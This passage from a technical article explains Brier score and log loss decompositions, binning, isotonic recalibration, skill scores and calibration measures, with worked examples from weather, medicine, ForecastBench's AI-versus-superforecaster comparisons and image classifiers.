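The terms are again miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the Brier score, d is the squared difference and the formula is Murphy's. For log loss, H is the entropy and d(p, r) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(r‖p), so

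log loss = Σ w_k KL(r_k‖p_k) − Σ w_k KL(r_k‖b) + entropy of b.

Swapping the two arguments changes the value. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives them in the opposite order, which is correct only if the second argument supplies the weights.

For the rain forecaster, the divergence between stated and observed rates is 0.044 in the 10% group and 0.023 in the 70% group, with an average of 0.033. The resolution is 0.086 and the entropy of a 40% base rate is 0.673. The log loss is 0.033 − 0.086 + 0.673 = 0.620, and scoring the 1,000 days one by one gives the same figure. The two groups' errors count equally in the Brier score, but log loss penalises the understated small risk about twice as heavily. Miscalibration cancels a quarter of the resolution under the Brier score and nearly two-fifths under log loss.

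The difference can be much larger. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* works through 64 forecasts that use only the values 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The Brier score is 0.199, which is 0.012 for miscalibration, minus 0.061 for resolution, plus 0.249 for uncertainty, with a small rounding difference. The miscalibration term is small under the Brier score but infinite under log loss, because two of the eight events with a 0% forecast happened and one of the eight with a 100% forecast did not.

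Bröcker also proves that a better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution as a less-informed one under every strictly proper score. He uses DeGroot and Fienberg's definition of better informed, in which forecaster A is *sufficient* for forecaster B if someone who sees only A's forecasts could use them, adding random noise if necessary, to produce forecasts with the same statistical record as B's. For example, a forecaster who uses ten percentages is sufficient for a colleague who rounds those same forecasts to "low" and "high". A's total score may still be worse than B's, because A may be worse calibrated.

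### How bins distort the parts

So far each group has contained one repeated percentage, but most models produce values such as 0.1374 that rarely repeat. If every forecast is its own group, the observed frequency in each group is 0 or 1. Recalibration then makes every forecast perfect, so the whole score counts as miscalibration and resolution is as high as possible. To avoid this, analysts sort the forecasts into *bins*, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treat each bin as a group with its average forecast as p_k.

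The three parts need not add up to the Brier score when different forecasts are grouped into one bin. Suppose a model gives 2% to half its cases and 18% to the other half, and an analyst puts them all in one bin from 0% to 20%. The average forecast is 10%. If the model is right about both halves, the event happens in 10% of all cases, so miscalibration and resolution are both zero and the parts add up to 0.09. The actual Brier score is 0.084. Now suppose the model has the two halves the wrong way round, so that its 2% cases have an 18% risk and its 18% cases have a 2% risk. The binned parts are the same, but the actual score is 0.109. Binned miscalibration is still zero because the model's ninefold understatement of risk in one half is cancelled in the average by its overstatement in the other.

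Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the three parts need two more terms to add up to the Brier score, one for how much the forecasts vary within each bin and one for how strongly that variation is related to the outcomes. Both terms are zero when all the forecasts in a bin are equal. In a test on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the tropical Pacific would be warmer than usual, the true score was 0.19, and with few bins the three standard parts added up to as much as 25% more.

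They add the two extra terms to the resolution. Siegert's score differences put them in the miscalibration term instead, since the parts then add up to the real score by construction. This choice hardly mattered in his own example, 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last. The recalibration method mattered much more. When he used the frequencies in five bins, the miscalibration term was 0.022. When he fitted a smooth curve instead, it was 0.010 and the resolution fell from 0.125 to 0.113, even though the forecasts and their score of 0.139 were the same.

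More bins reduce the cancellation but add more random error. Take a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, ten times each. Ten cases with a 5% risk produce 0.5 events on average, but the actual number must be whole. The event rate in every bin therefore misses the forecast by some random amount, and squaring makes all the misses positive. For a bin of n cases with risk r, the expected squared miss is r(1 − r)/n. Averaged over the ten bins, this gives an expected miscalibration term of 0.017, which is more than the 0.01 of the rain forecaster, who really is miscalibrated. With 1,000 forecasts instead of 100, the expected term drops to 0.0017.

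Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, find that the standard formulas overestimate miscalibration, underestimate uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. They prove that no unbiased decomposition exists and propose a less biased one. Part of the apparent miscalibration is therefore noise that recalibrating the forecasts could not remove. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the observed parts make the score after recalibration look better than it would be. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) derives approximate margins of error for each part, which help show whether a difference between two models is larger than chance would produce.

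### Isotonic regression in place of bins

The number of bins is usually arbitrary, and it can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plot one set of rain forecasts with nine, ten and eleven bins and get three drastically different diagrams. Giving each bin the same number of forecasts doesn't remove the instability, typically because many identical forecasts fall at the edge of a bin.

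Their alternative, called CORP, sets the bins from the data using *isotonic regression*. It assumes only that the event does not become rarer as the stated probability rises. The calculation works upward from the lowest forecast. Wherever the observed frequency drops from one forecast value to the next, it merges the two into one bin and gives that bin the event's frequency across both. It keeps merging neighbouring bins that are out of order until the frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

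Kolassa's five forecast values have observed frequencies of 25%, 19%, 45%, 75% and 88%. Only the first two are out of order. Merging them gives 5 events in 24 cases, or 21%, and the other three stay unchanged. The resulting frequencies are the recalibrated forecasts, and Siegert's score differences then give the three parts. The parts always add up exactly, none can be negative, and the method works for any proper score. If the frequencies are already in increasing order, the parts for the Brier score are the same as Murphy's.

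The two methods give different results for the forecaster with the backwards labels. The frequency falls from 60% to 20% as the stated probability rises, so CORP merges all the forecasts into a single group at 40%. The resolution is then zero and the miscalibration term is 0.12, whereas Murphy's formula gives a resolution of 0.04 and a miscalibration term of 0.16. Giving no credit for a backwards ranking seems right for a user who takes the forecasts at face value, but it also means that CORP's miscalibration term understates how far the stated probabilities are from the frequencies.

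The preprint *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) applies CORP to forecasts of whether it would rain the next day in Niamey, Niger, on 86 days in the summer of 2016. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts supplied the first set of forecasts, from an *ensemble* of 52 forecasts run side by side.

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
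|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Reference forecast based on past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble scored worse than stating the base rate every day, which would have scored 0.244. Its resolution was the second best of the four, which suggests that it could help distinguish rainy days from dry ones in Niamey despite its poor total score. The score was poor because the percentages were miscalibrated. On days when the ensemble gave anything from 40% to 81%, it rained 48% of the time. The statistical correction removed nearly three-quarters of the miscalibration, but the corrected forecasts also had a third less resolution. With only 86 days, some of these gaps may be due to chance.

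To help readers judge that, Dimitriadis and colleagues add a band around the diagonal that shows how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. The band assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for rain on successive days.

CORP removes the arbitrary choice of bins but still has the small-sample problem. If all the forecasts differ and the events with the two highest forecasts both happen, the method recalibrates both forecasts to 100%, which two cases are too few to justify. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) used isotonic regression on insurance premiums with two versions of the miscalibration formula. One seemed to give too low a figure and the other too high, but checking this would require knowing the true risks. According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), the best way to estimate the recalibrated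 forecast is still debated.

AI researchers have begun to use the method with these limits in mind. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses CORP to describe where differences in Brier score come from, but bases its main result on the ordinary Brier score, computed on fresh data. It also compares the three parts of the score only within each dataset, because the datasets have different base rates and so different uncertainty terms.

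## When is a score good, and can scores on different questions be compared?

No particular Brier score counts as good, because the best possible score depends on the risks being forecast. If an event has a risk of r, a forecaster who knows that risk has an expected score of r(1 − r). This is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for a risk of 10% and about 0.01 for a risk of 1%. For a set of events with different risks, the best possible expected score is the average of these values. If the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that average is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, or about 0.167. The best possible log loss also depends on the risks, and its expected value is 0.5 when they are evenly spread.

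Suppose a hospital accepts only programs that predict cardiac arrest with a Brier score below 0.1. A program that outputs the base rate b for every patient will pass whenever b is below about 11%, because its score, b(1 − b), is then less than 0.1. If fewer than 10% of patients have a cardiac arrest, a program that outputs 0% for everyone will pass too. But a program that outputs each patient's exact risk will fail, with a score of about 0.167, if those risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

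### Five misconceptions

Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, lists five mistaken beliefs that clinical researchers may hold:

1. *A score of 0 means a perfect model.* A model scores 0 only if every forecast is 0% or 100% and every one is right. Most medical risks lie somewhere in between, so a score of 0 more likely points to an error.
2. *The model with the lower score is better.* This can be false if researchers tested the models on different patients.
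3. *A low score means good calibration.* It may only mean that the outcomes were easy to predict.
4. *A model that scores about the same as the base rate is useless.* If all patients have similar risks, even a perfect model scores about the same as the base rate.
5. *A reasonable model cannot score worse than the base rate.* In a small sample it can, by chance.

Hoessly tested these beliefs on simulated patients with known risks. In each run, Hoessly drew a true risk for each of 300 or 1,000 patients, then used that risk as the probability that the patient had the condition and drew the outcome at random. Hoessly scored several sets of forecasts against these outcomes, including the true risks, the true risks plus 10 percentage points, and the true risks with random errors. Each setting had 5,000 runs. Some of the true risks came from simple mathematical distributions, and others came from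 two models fitted to an American health survey of 2007–2008, one for osteoporosis (7% of the people) and one for smoking (26.3%).

The perfect model had a median Brier score of 0.167 with evenly spread risks, 0.168 for smoking and 0.054 for osteoporosis. Adding 10 percentage points to every osteoporosis forecast raised the median only to 0.064. This biased model predicts about 17 cases per hundred people instead of 7, but its score is still far lower than the perfect smoking model's.

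A forecast error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score. But if the true risk rises from 10% to 20%, the expected score rises by 0.07, from 0.09 to 0.16, even if the forecast equals the true risk both times. The score also doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. With evenly spread risks, the median score was 0.176 both for forecasts that were 10 points too high and for forecasts that were 10 points off in a random direction, although only the first group overstated the average risk.

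Chance can also hide a bias of this size. With 300 patients, the perfect osteoporosis model scored between 0.037 and 0.074 in 95% of runs, and the biased one between 0.050 and 0.080. If researchers tested the two models on separate samples, the biased one could easily get the better score. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which a quarter of the samples had 353 patients or fewer.

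Testing both models on the same patients removes most of these problems, but people may still disagree with the resulting ranking. For a patient with a 10% risk, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125. Lower scores are better, so the model that rules the event out ranks higher, although many people would prefer the one that overstates the danger.

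### Skill scores

The formula for a *skill score*, with the base rate as the usual reference forecast, is

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference score).

A skill score of 100% requires a perfect score of zero. A forecaster who only matches the reference gets 0%, and one who does worse gets a negative skill score. The rain forecaster in the earlier example had a Brier score of 0.21, and the base rate scored 0.24, so the skill score is 1 − 0.21/0.24 = 12.5%. Suppose a hospital program has a Brier score of 0.045 on a ward where 5% of patients have an arrest. Stating 5% for everyone would score 0.0475, so the program's skill score is only about 5%. Its Brier score looked much better than the rain forecaster's because arrests are rarer than rain.

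The skill score corrects for the base rate but not for how much the true risks differ from case to case. If b is the base rate, a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is b(1 − b) minus the variance of the true risks, so the highest skill anyone can expect is roughly that variance divided by b(1 − b). When every case has the same risk, the variance is zero, and even a perfect forecaster has zero skill. The table shows this effect in Hoessly's simulations, with the median Brier scores Hoessly reports and skill scores calculated from those medians and the base rates.

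| True risks | Base rate | Forecasts | Brier score | Base-rate score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | Perfect | 0.167 | 0.250 | 33% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | Random errors of up to 20 points | 0.179 | 0.250 | 28% |
| Loosely clustered around 50% | 50% | Perfect | 0.200 | 0.250 | 20% |
| Smoking | 26.3% | Perfect | 0.168 | 0.194 | 13% |
| Smoking | 26.3% | 10 points too high | 0.178 | 0.194 | 8% |
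| Osteoporosis | 7% | Perfect | 0.054 | 0.065 | 17% |
| Osteoporosis | 7% | 10 points too high | 0.064 | 0.065 | 2% |

The skill score shows the bias in the osteoporosis model much more clearly than the Brier score does. But in the first three rows, which all have a base rate of 50%, the forecasts with random errors have higher skill scores than the perfect forecasts for the clustered risks. (Hoessly's text attributes the 0.200 to a tighter cluster, but a perfect forecaster would score 0.227 for that cluster, with a skill of only 9%.) Outside a simulation nobody knows the true risks, so a low skill score may be due to a poor forecaster or to cases that nobody could tell apart.

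Even a perfect forecaster can have negative skill. In 6% of runs with 300 patients and risks spread between 0 and 20%, forecasting each patient's true risk scored worse than forecasting the base rate for everyone. The expected advantage of the true risks was only 0.003, and the base rate was calculated from the same patients' outcomes, which a forecaster could not have known in advance.

### ForecastBench and question difficulty

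When two forecasters answer the same questions, the difference between their scores is easier to interpret because both face the same difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments), gives an example in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On 16 Senate races, the superforecasters' forecasts from the day before the election had a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for prices on the betting site Polymarket. These figures count Alaska, which was still too close to call, as a win for Mary Peltola. If her opponent won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. That one result would change both scores by more than the original 0.015 gap between them, but the superforecasters would be ahead either way.

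Superforecasters also had a score of 0.086 in March 2026 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people on forecasts of real events. The questions were different, so the match is a coincidence. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds ask what a score of 0.086 means and propose converting it to a *Brier Index*, (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Higher is better on this scale, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50. The conversion makes the units more familiar, but it doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the questions.

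ForecastBench faces that difficulty because its forecasters answer different questions. It issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, generated from records such as stock prices, temperatures and riot counts, and half are *market questions*, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best AI model on the benchmark in October 2025, had answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered.

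The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, measured how much question difficulty affects scores. He ran each of 12 configurations of AI forecasting systems five times on 400 ForecastBench questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between systems for only 2.7%. The remaining 35.1% came from variation between attempts and from individual systems being better at some questions than at others. Some questions were close to coin tosses, such as whether a share price would rise, and every system did about as well as chance on them. Others had nearly certain answers, such as whether deaths from conflict in Finland would rise more than tenfold.

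Questions vary so much that two systems can have different average scores simply because they answered different questions. Murphy's system had a Brier Index of 73.3 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 70.5, but Grok answered only one of the two sets of questions. On the set both answered, the gap was 1.4 points instead of 2.8, and chance could explain it.

ForecastBench addresses this with a *difficulty-adjusted* Brier score. For a market question, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the price implied a 90% chance and the event did not happen. The market scores 0.81, a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64, and the adjusted score is −0.17. On another question the price implied a 2% chance, and again the event did not happen. A forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01, the market scores 0.0004, and the adjusted score is about +0.01. The second forecaster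 has the better raw score because the question was easier, but the first has the better adjusted score because they improved on the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. It models each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and chooses the numbers that best fit the scores. Systems that answered both old and new questions make it possible to compare the superforecasters of 2024 with the latest models. This comparison becomes less reliable as the sets of questions diverge.

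*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found from 423,396 market forecasts that the market adjustment has its own bias. When the market's Brier score on a question is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher, so subtracting the full 0.10 makes forecasters who happened to get hard questions look better than they are. Correcting this bias would improve the superforecasters' score by a negligible 0.0006.

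Published figures from different dates are harder to compare. Before publishing a score, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions and converts the result to the Brier Index. Between April and August 2026, the average difficulty rose by 37%, and the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Their adjusted score stayed the same, at 0.017 better than the market.

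### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In October 2025, superforecasters led ForecastBench with an adjusted score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. By July 2026, that lead had shrunk. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reports no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best AI systems, which came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time.

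A test that finds no difference between two forecasters does not prove that they are equally good, particularly when few questions have resolved. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. On market questions, Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, but the margins of error overlap, running from about 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi's system and from about 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters. The Institute wrote that the results fit equal performance better than an AI lead, and that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

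Good Judgment disputed the announcement. It has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' judgement. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares constantly improving AI systems with people who worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that these forecasters had many questions and very little time, and that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from. A system that reaches parity with those forecasts has therefore not necessarily matched a team of superforecasters who discuss a question and revise their answers, which is how the company normally works.

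Good Judgment also suspects the leading systems of copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price from ten days before the deadline, and Bastani and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and these prices. However, copying cannot fully explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters also saw the older price, and a system that copied it would score about 0.008 worse than the market price on the due date. A system that looked up the latest price would only equal the market.

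Few entries on this benchmark beat the market. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating it, but neither result is significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand.

Metaculus runs a contest in which current professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions, so the human baseline is not frozen. In July, Good Judgment cited it as evidence that the professionals were well ahead. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still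 did better than every individual bot.

The results of two contests with different weaknesses therefore both indicate that the best AI systems are about level with the best human forecasters on questions of this kind. Alexander (2026) reached the same conclusion in November in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but considers it an open question how far this success extends to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline.

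## How can a miscalibrated model get a good score?

Testing two models on the same cases makes the comparison fair, but the winner can still be badly miscalibrated. Strict propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities have a better expected score than any other forecast. It doesn't guarantee that the better-scoring of two imperfect models is calibrated, or that a model with a good score makes only small errors.

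*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) gives conditions under which the better-informed of two forecasters wins under every scoring rule that rewards honesty. Both must use correct models with no estimation error, and one must have all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the rule. The conditions almost never hold in practice, because any model fitted to limited data has some estimation error. In Patton's example, professional economists forecast American inflation better than consumers under squared error, but consumers did better under a rule that penalised errors in one direction more heavily.

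### Predicting 90 events when 270 happen

Suppose a hospital tests its program on 10,000 patients. The program gives 9,000 of them a 1% risk of cardiac arrest, and 3% of these patients have one. It gives the other 1,000 a 60% risk, and 60% of them have one. In the larger group, the program predicts 90 arrests and 270 occur.

The average Brier score in the large group is (0.01 − 0.03)² + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0295. In the small group it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The overall score is 0.9 × 0.0295 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.05055. If the developers changed every 1% prediction to 3%, the score would be 0.05019. This correction would remove a threefold understatement of risk for nine patients in ten, but improve the Brier score by only 0.00036, or 0.7%.

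Log loss improves more, falling 5.9% from 0.200 to 0.189. But someone who sees only the 0.200 cannot tell that a better-labelled version of the same program would have scored 0.189.

The table adds three other forecasters for the same patients. The rival program is perfectly calibrated but worse at finding high-risk patients. It gives a risk of 51% to 1,000 patients, of whom 510 have an arrest, and 4% to the other 9,000, of whom 360 do.

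| Forecaster | Stated risks | Calibrated? | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1% and 60% | No | 0.05055 | 0.200 |
| Corrected program | 3% and 60% | Yes | 0.05019 | 0.189 |
| Program that rounds 1% down to zero | 0% and 60% | No | 0.05100 | infinite |
| Rival program | 4% and 51% | Yes | 0.05955 | 0.220 |
| Base rate for everyone | 8.7% | Yes | 0.07943 | 0.296 |

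Both scores rank the original program above the calibrated rival. Under the Brier score, even a program that assigns zero risk to 9,000 patients clearly beats the rival. A skill score doesn't reveal the problem either, since the original program has a Brier skill of 36.4% and the corrected one 36.8%.

### Why the score barely changes

Murphy's three terms here are 0.07943 for uncertainty, 0.02924 for resolution and 0.00036 for miscalibration. Separating the 60% patients from the rest improves the program's score about 80 times as much as its understatement worsens it. Because the score combines these terms, a model that sorts cases well can still get a good score despite a good deal of miscalibration.

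Suppose the developers find a blood test that splits the 1,000 high-risk patients into 500 with a 54% risk and 500 with a 66% risk. Using the test would lower the Brier score by 0.00036, the same amount as correcting the predicted risks of all 9,000 other patients. A development team that cares only about the Brier score therefore has no reason to prefer one improvement to the other. The correction would lower log loss about 16 times as much as the test would.

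Betting markets show the same trade-off in practice. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports in its October 2025 results that market prices had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069, worse than all five language models it features. Yet the market's Brier score of 0.187 was second only to GPT-5's 0.184. Llama-4-Scout had a better ECE, 0.060, but a much worse Brier score, 0.219. Both were scored on the same events, so the market's better Brier score presumably came from higher resolution.

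The hospital's correction also counts for little because the Brier score squares each error. The gap between 1% and 3% is 0.02, which shrinks to 0.0004 when squared, just as Hoessly's 10-point bias shrank to 0.01.

Sampling noise can easily hide the remaining possible gain of 0.00036. If the hospital repeated its test on new patients of the same two kinds, the program's Brier score would fall between about 0.047 and 0.054 in 95% of tests, a range far too wide for that gain to be noticeable. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which used 1,367 events, the margin of error on the market's score was ±0.006, about 17 times that gain.

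The noise hides the error only from someone who looks at the total score. Scoring the original and corrected forecasts on the same 10,000 patients would show a clear difference, and simply counting arrests would also reveal the error. If the risk in the large group really were 1%, the count would rarely differ from the expected 90 by more than 20, so chance could not plausibly explain a count of 270. In a test of 300 patients, however, the program would predict about three arrests in the large group and about eight would occur, which an assessor could attribute to chance.

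Another check, Spiegelhalter's test of calibration, compares a model's actual score with the score expected if its probabilities were right. For the hospital program, the expected Brier score is about 0.9 × 0.0099 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.033. The actual score of 0.051 is about 18 standard errors higher. The test can miss errors that cancel, such as a risk overstated in some cases and understated in others.

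*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) applies the test to 21 kinds of model on 30 yes-or-no prediction tasks, with five tests per task. XGBoost, a popular method for tables of data, was significantly miscalibrated in 96.7% of its 150 tests. Recalibrating it lowered the average test statistic from 8.70 to 1.26, below the significance threshold of 1.96, but improved the Brier score by only 5.0%. For LightGBM, a similar method, the test found miscalibration in 80.7% of cases, and recalibration improved the Brier score by 1.5%. Log loss improved more, by 11–13% for XGBoost and about 6% for LightGBM. The 96.7% measures how often the error was detectable, not how large it was, because even a tiny error is significant if the test set is big enough.

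Image models show the same pattern. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested a widely used image classifier on 40,000 photographs. They recalibrated it with *temperature scaling*, which uses a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.094 to 0.026 but lowered the Brier score by only 3%.

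### Judging by calibration alone

One response to scores that can hide poor calibration is to grade models on calibration instead. This has some appeal, because people can take a calibrated forecast at face value. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* argues that a risk-averse person can sometimes do better with the forecaster who has the lower ECE, even if that forecaster's Brier score is much worse.

But ECE would not have caught the hospital's problem. The program's ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, less than half the ECE of the best-calibrated of the five language models. ECE doesn't square the gaps, but it still measures them in percentage points, so tripling a small risk still counts as a minor error.

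Forecasters who know nothing about individual cases can also score well on calibration. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days, is miscalibrated by 25 points every day and has a Brier score of 0.0625. By calibration alone, this forecaster ranks below the one who says 50% every day, even though the 75% and 25% forecasts are more useful for planning. In Manokhin's comparison of 21 models, one that always predicted the base rate had the best average rank for calibration and the worst for telling cases apart.

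*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example in which useful knowledge makes a forecaster look less calibrated. One hundred cardinals meet to elect a pope, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability of winning. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the front-runners win and none of the others do. The informed forecaster's scores are still lower, and therefore better, with a Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 and a log loss of 0.032 against 0.056.

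The apparent miscalibration may not be real. The forecaster gave each of the five front-runners a 10% chance, or 50% combined, and over many conclaves one of them might well win half the time. But in any single conclave, either one of the five wins or none does, so the observed frequency is 20% or 0% and cannot match the stated 10%.

Chidambaram and Ge exploited this weakness by keeping the image classifier's chosen label for every photograph but replacing its confidence with one fixed number, its average accuracy on 10,000 other photographs. The ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, far below what any of the genuine recalibration methods achieved. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% because the labels were the same. But the confidence no longer showed which answers were doubtful, and log loss rose from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275. Someone who saw only accuracy and ECE would conclude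 that the model had improved, and Chidambaram and Ge list several widely cited papers that report only those two measures and close variants.

### When better calibration ruins the forecasts

Nobody would seriously use a fixed confidence, but *histogram binning*, a respected recalibration method, can do similar damage. It sorts forecasts into ranges and replaces each forecast with the event's frequency in its range. Gupta and Ramdas had recommended applying it to each image category separately, without making the resulting probabilities add up to 100%. This version beat every other method they tried on a variant of ECE. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, used their data to compute the Brier score and its parts.

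The table shows averages over seven image classifiers, tested on one set of photographs with 10 categories and another with 100. Each score is averaged over the categories and multiplied by 100. The smoothed method is isotonic regression with straight lines drawn between its steps, so that different forecasts stay different.

| Photographs | Method | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | Accuracy |
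|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories | None | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| 10 categories | Histogram binning | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| 10 categories | Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 | 95.0% |
| 100 categories | None | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| 100 categories | Histogram binning | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| 100 categories | Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

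With 10 categories, histogram binning removed six-sevenths of the miscalibration but more than doubled the Brier score. Calibration improved by 0.054, but resolution fell by 1.105 because the method gave the same probability to images that the classifier had distinguished. With 100 categories, where always predicting the base rate would score 0.99, the Brier skill dropped from 67% to 13%. When Resin rescaled the 10-category probabilities to add up to 100%, the miscalibration term rose to 0.070, slightly above its value before binning.

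*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. Binning methods ranked well on ECE but often left the model with a worse Brier score than no recalibration. The paper therefore ranks methods by how much they improve a proper score. Relabelling can't improve resolution, so any gain in the score must come from calibration, and any loss of resolution makes the score worse. This makes the change in a proper score after recalibration a good guide to calibration, even though the score alone is a poor one.

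### Lying to look calibrated

ECE is also flawed as a target because it isn't proper. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider cases whose true risks are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who states each true risk never repeats a number, so the observed frequency for each forecast is 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 0.33. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE close to zero.

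Sorting the forecasts into bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 cases and ten equal bins, the truthful forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.025, and the one who always says 50% has about 0.013. The truthful forecaster scores worse because the truthful forecasts occupy four bins, each with its own random error, while the constant forecast occupies only one. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes, under any calibration measure known before theirs.

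Forecasters who make a sequence of predictions can cheat in a subtler way. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) describes a period in which the chance of rain is 50% every day, followed by a period in which rain is impossible and one in which it is certain. Suppose each period lasts 1,000 days and it rains on 520 days of the first. An honest forecaster, who always gives the true probability, has an ECE of 0.007. A dishonest one can reduce the ECE to zero by also saying 50% on 40 of the days when rain is impossible, because it then rained on 520 of the 1,040 days with a 50% forecast, which is exactly half. The Brier score penalises each of these 40 false forecasts by 0.25, and together they raise the average over the 3,000 days by 0.0033.

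Hartline and colleagues construct a calibration measure that rewards truthful forecasts. For each possible cut-off, it adds up the gaps between forecast and outcome separately for the forecasts above and below the cut-off, squares the two totals and adds them. It then averages the results over all cut-offs. Random error contributes the same expected amount whatever the forecaster says, so merging forecasts no longer helps. But even this measure gives a base-rate forecaster almost no error once there are enough cases, because that forecaster is calibrated.

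### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. The proof uses a game against an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed method with no randomness, the opponent can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, which leaves the forecasts badly miscalibrated. But a forecaster who may choose forecasts at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the weather does.

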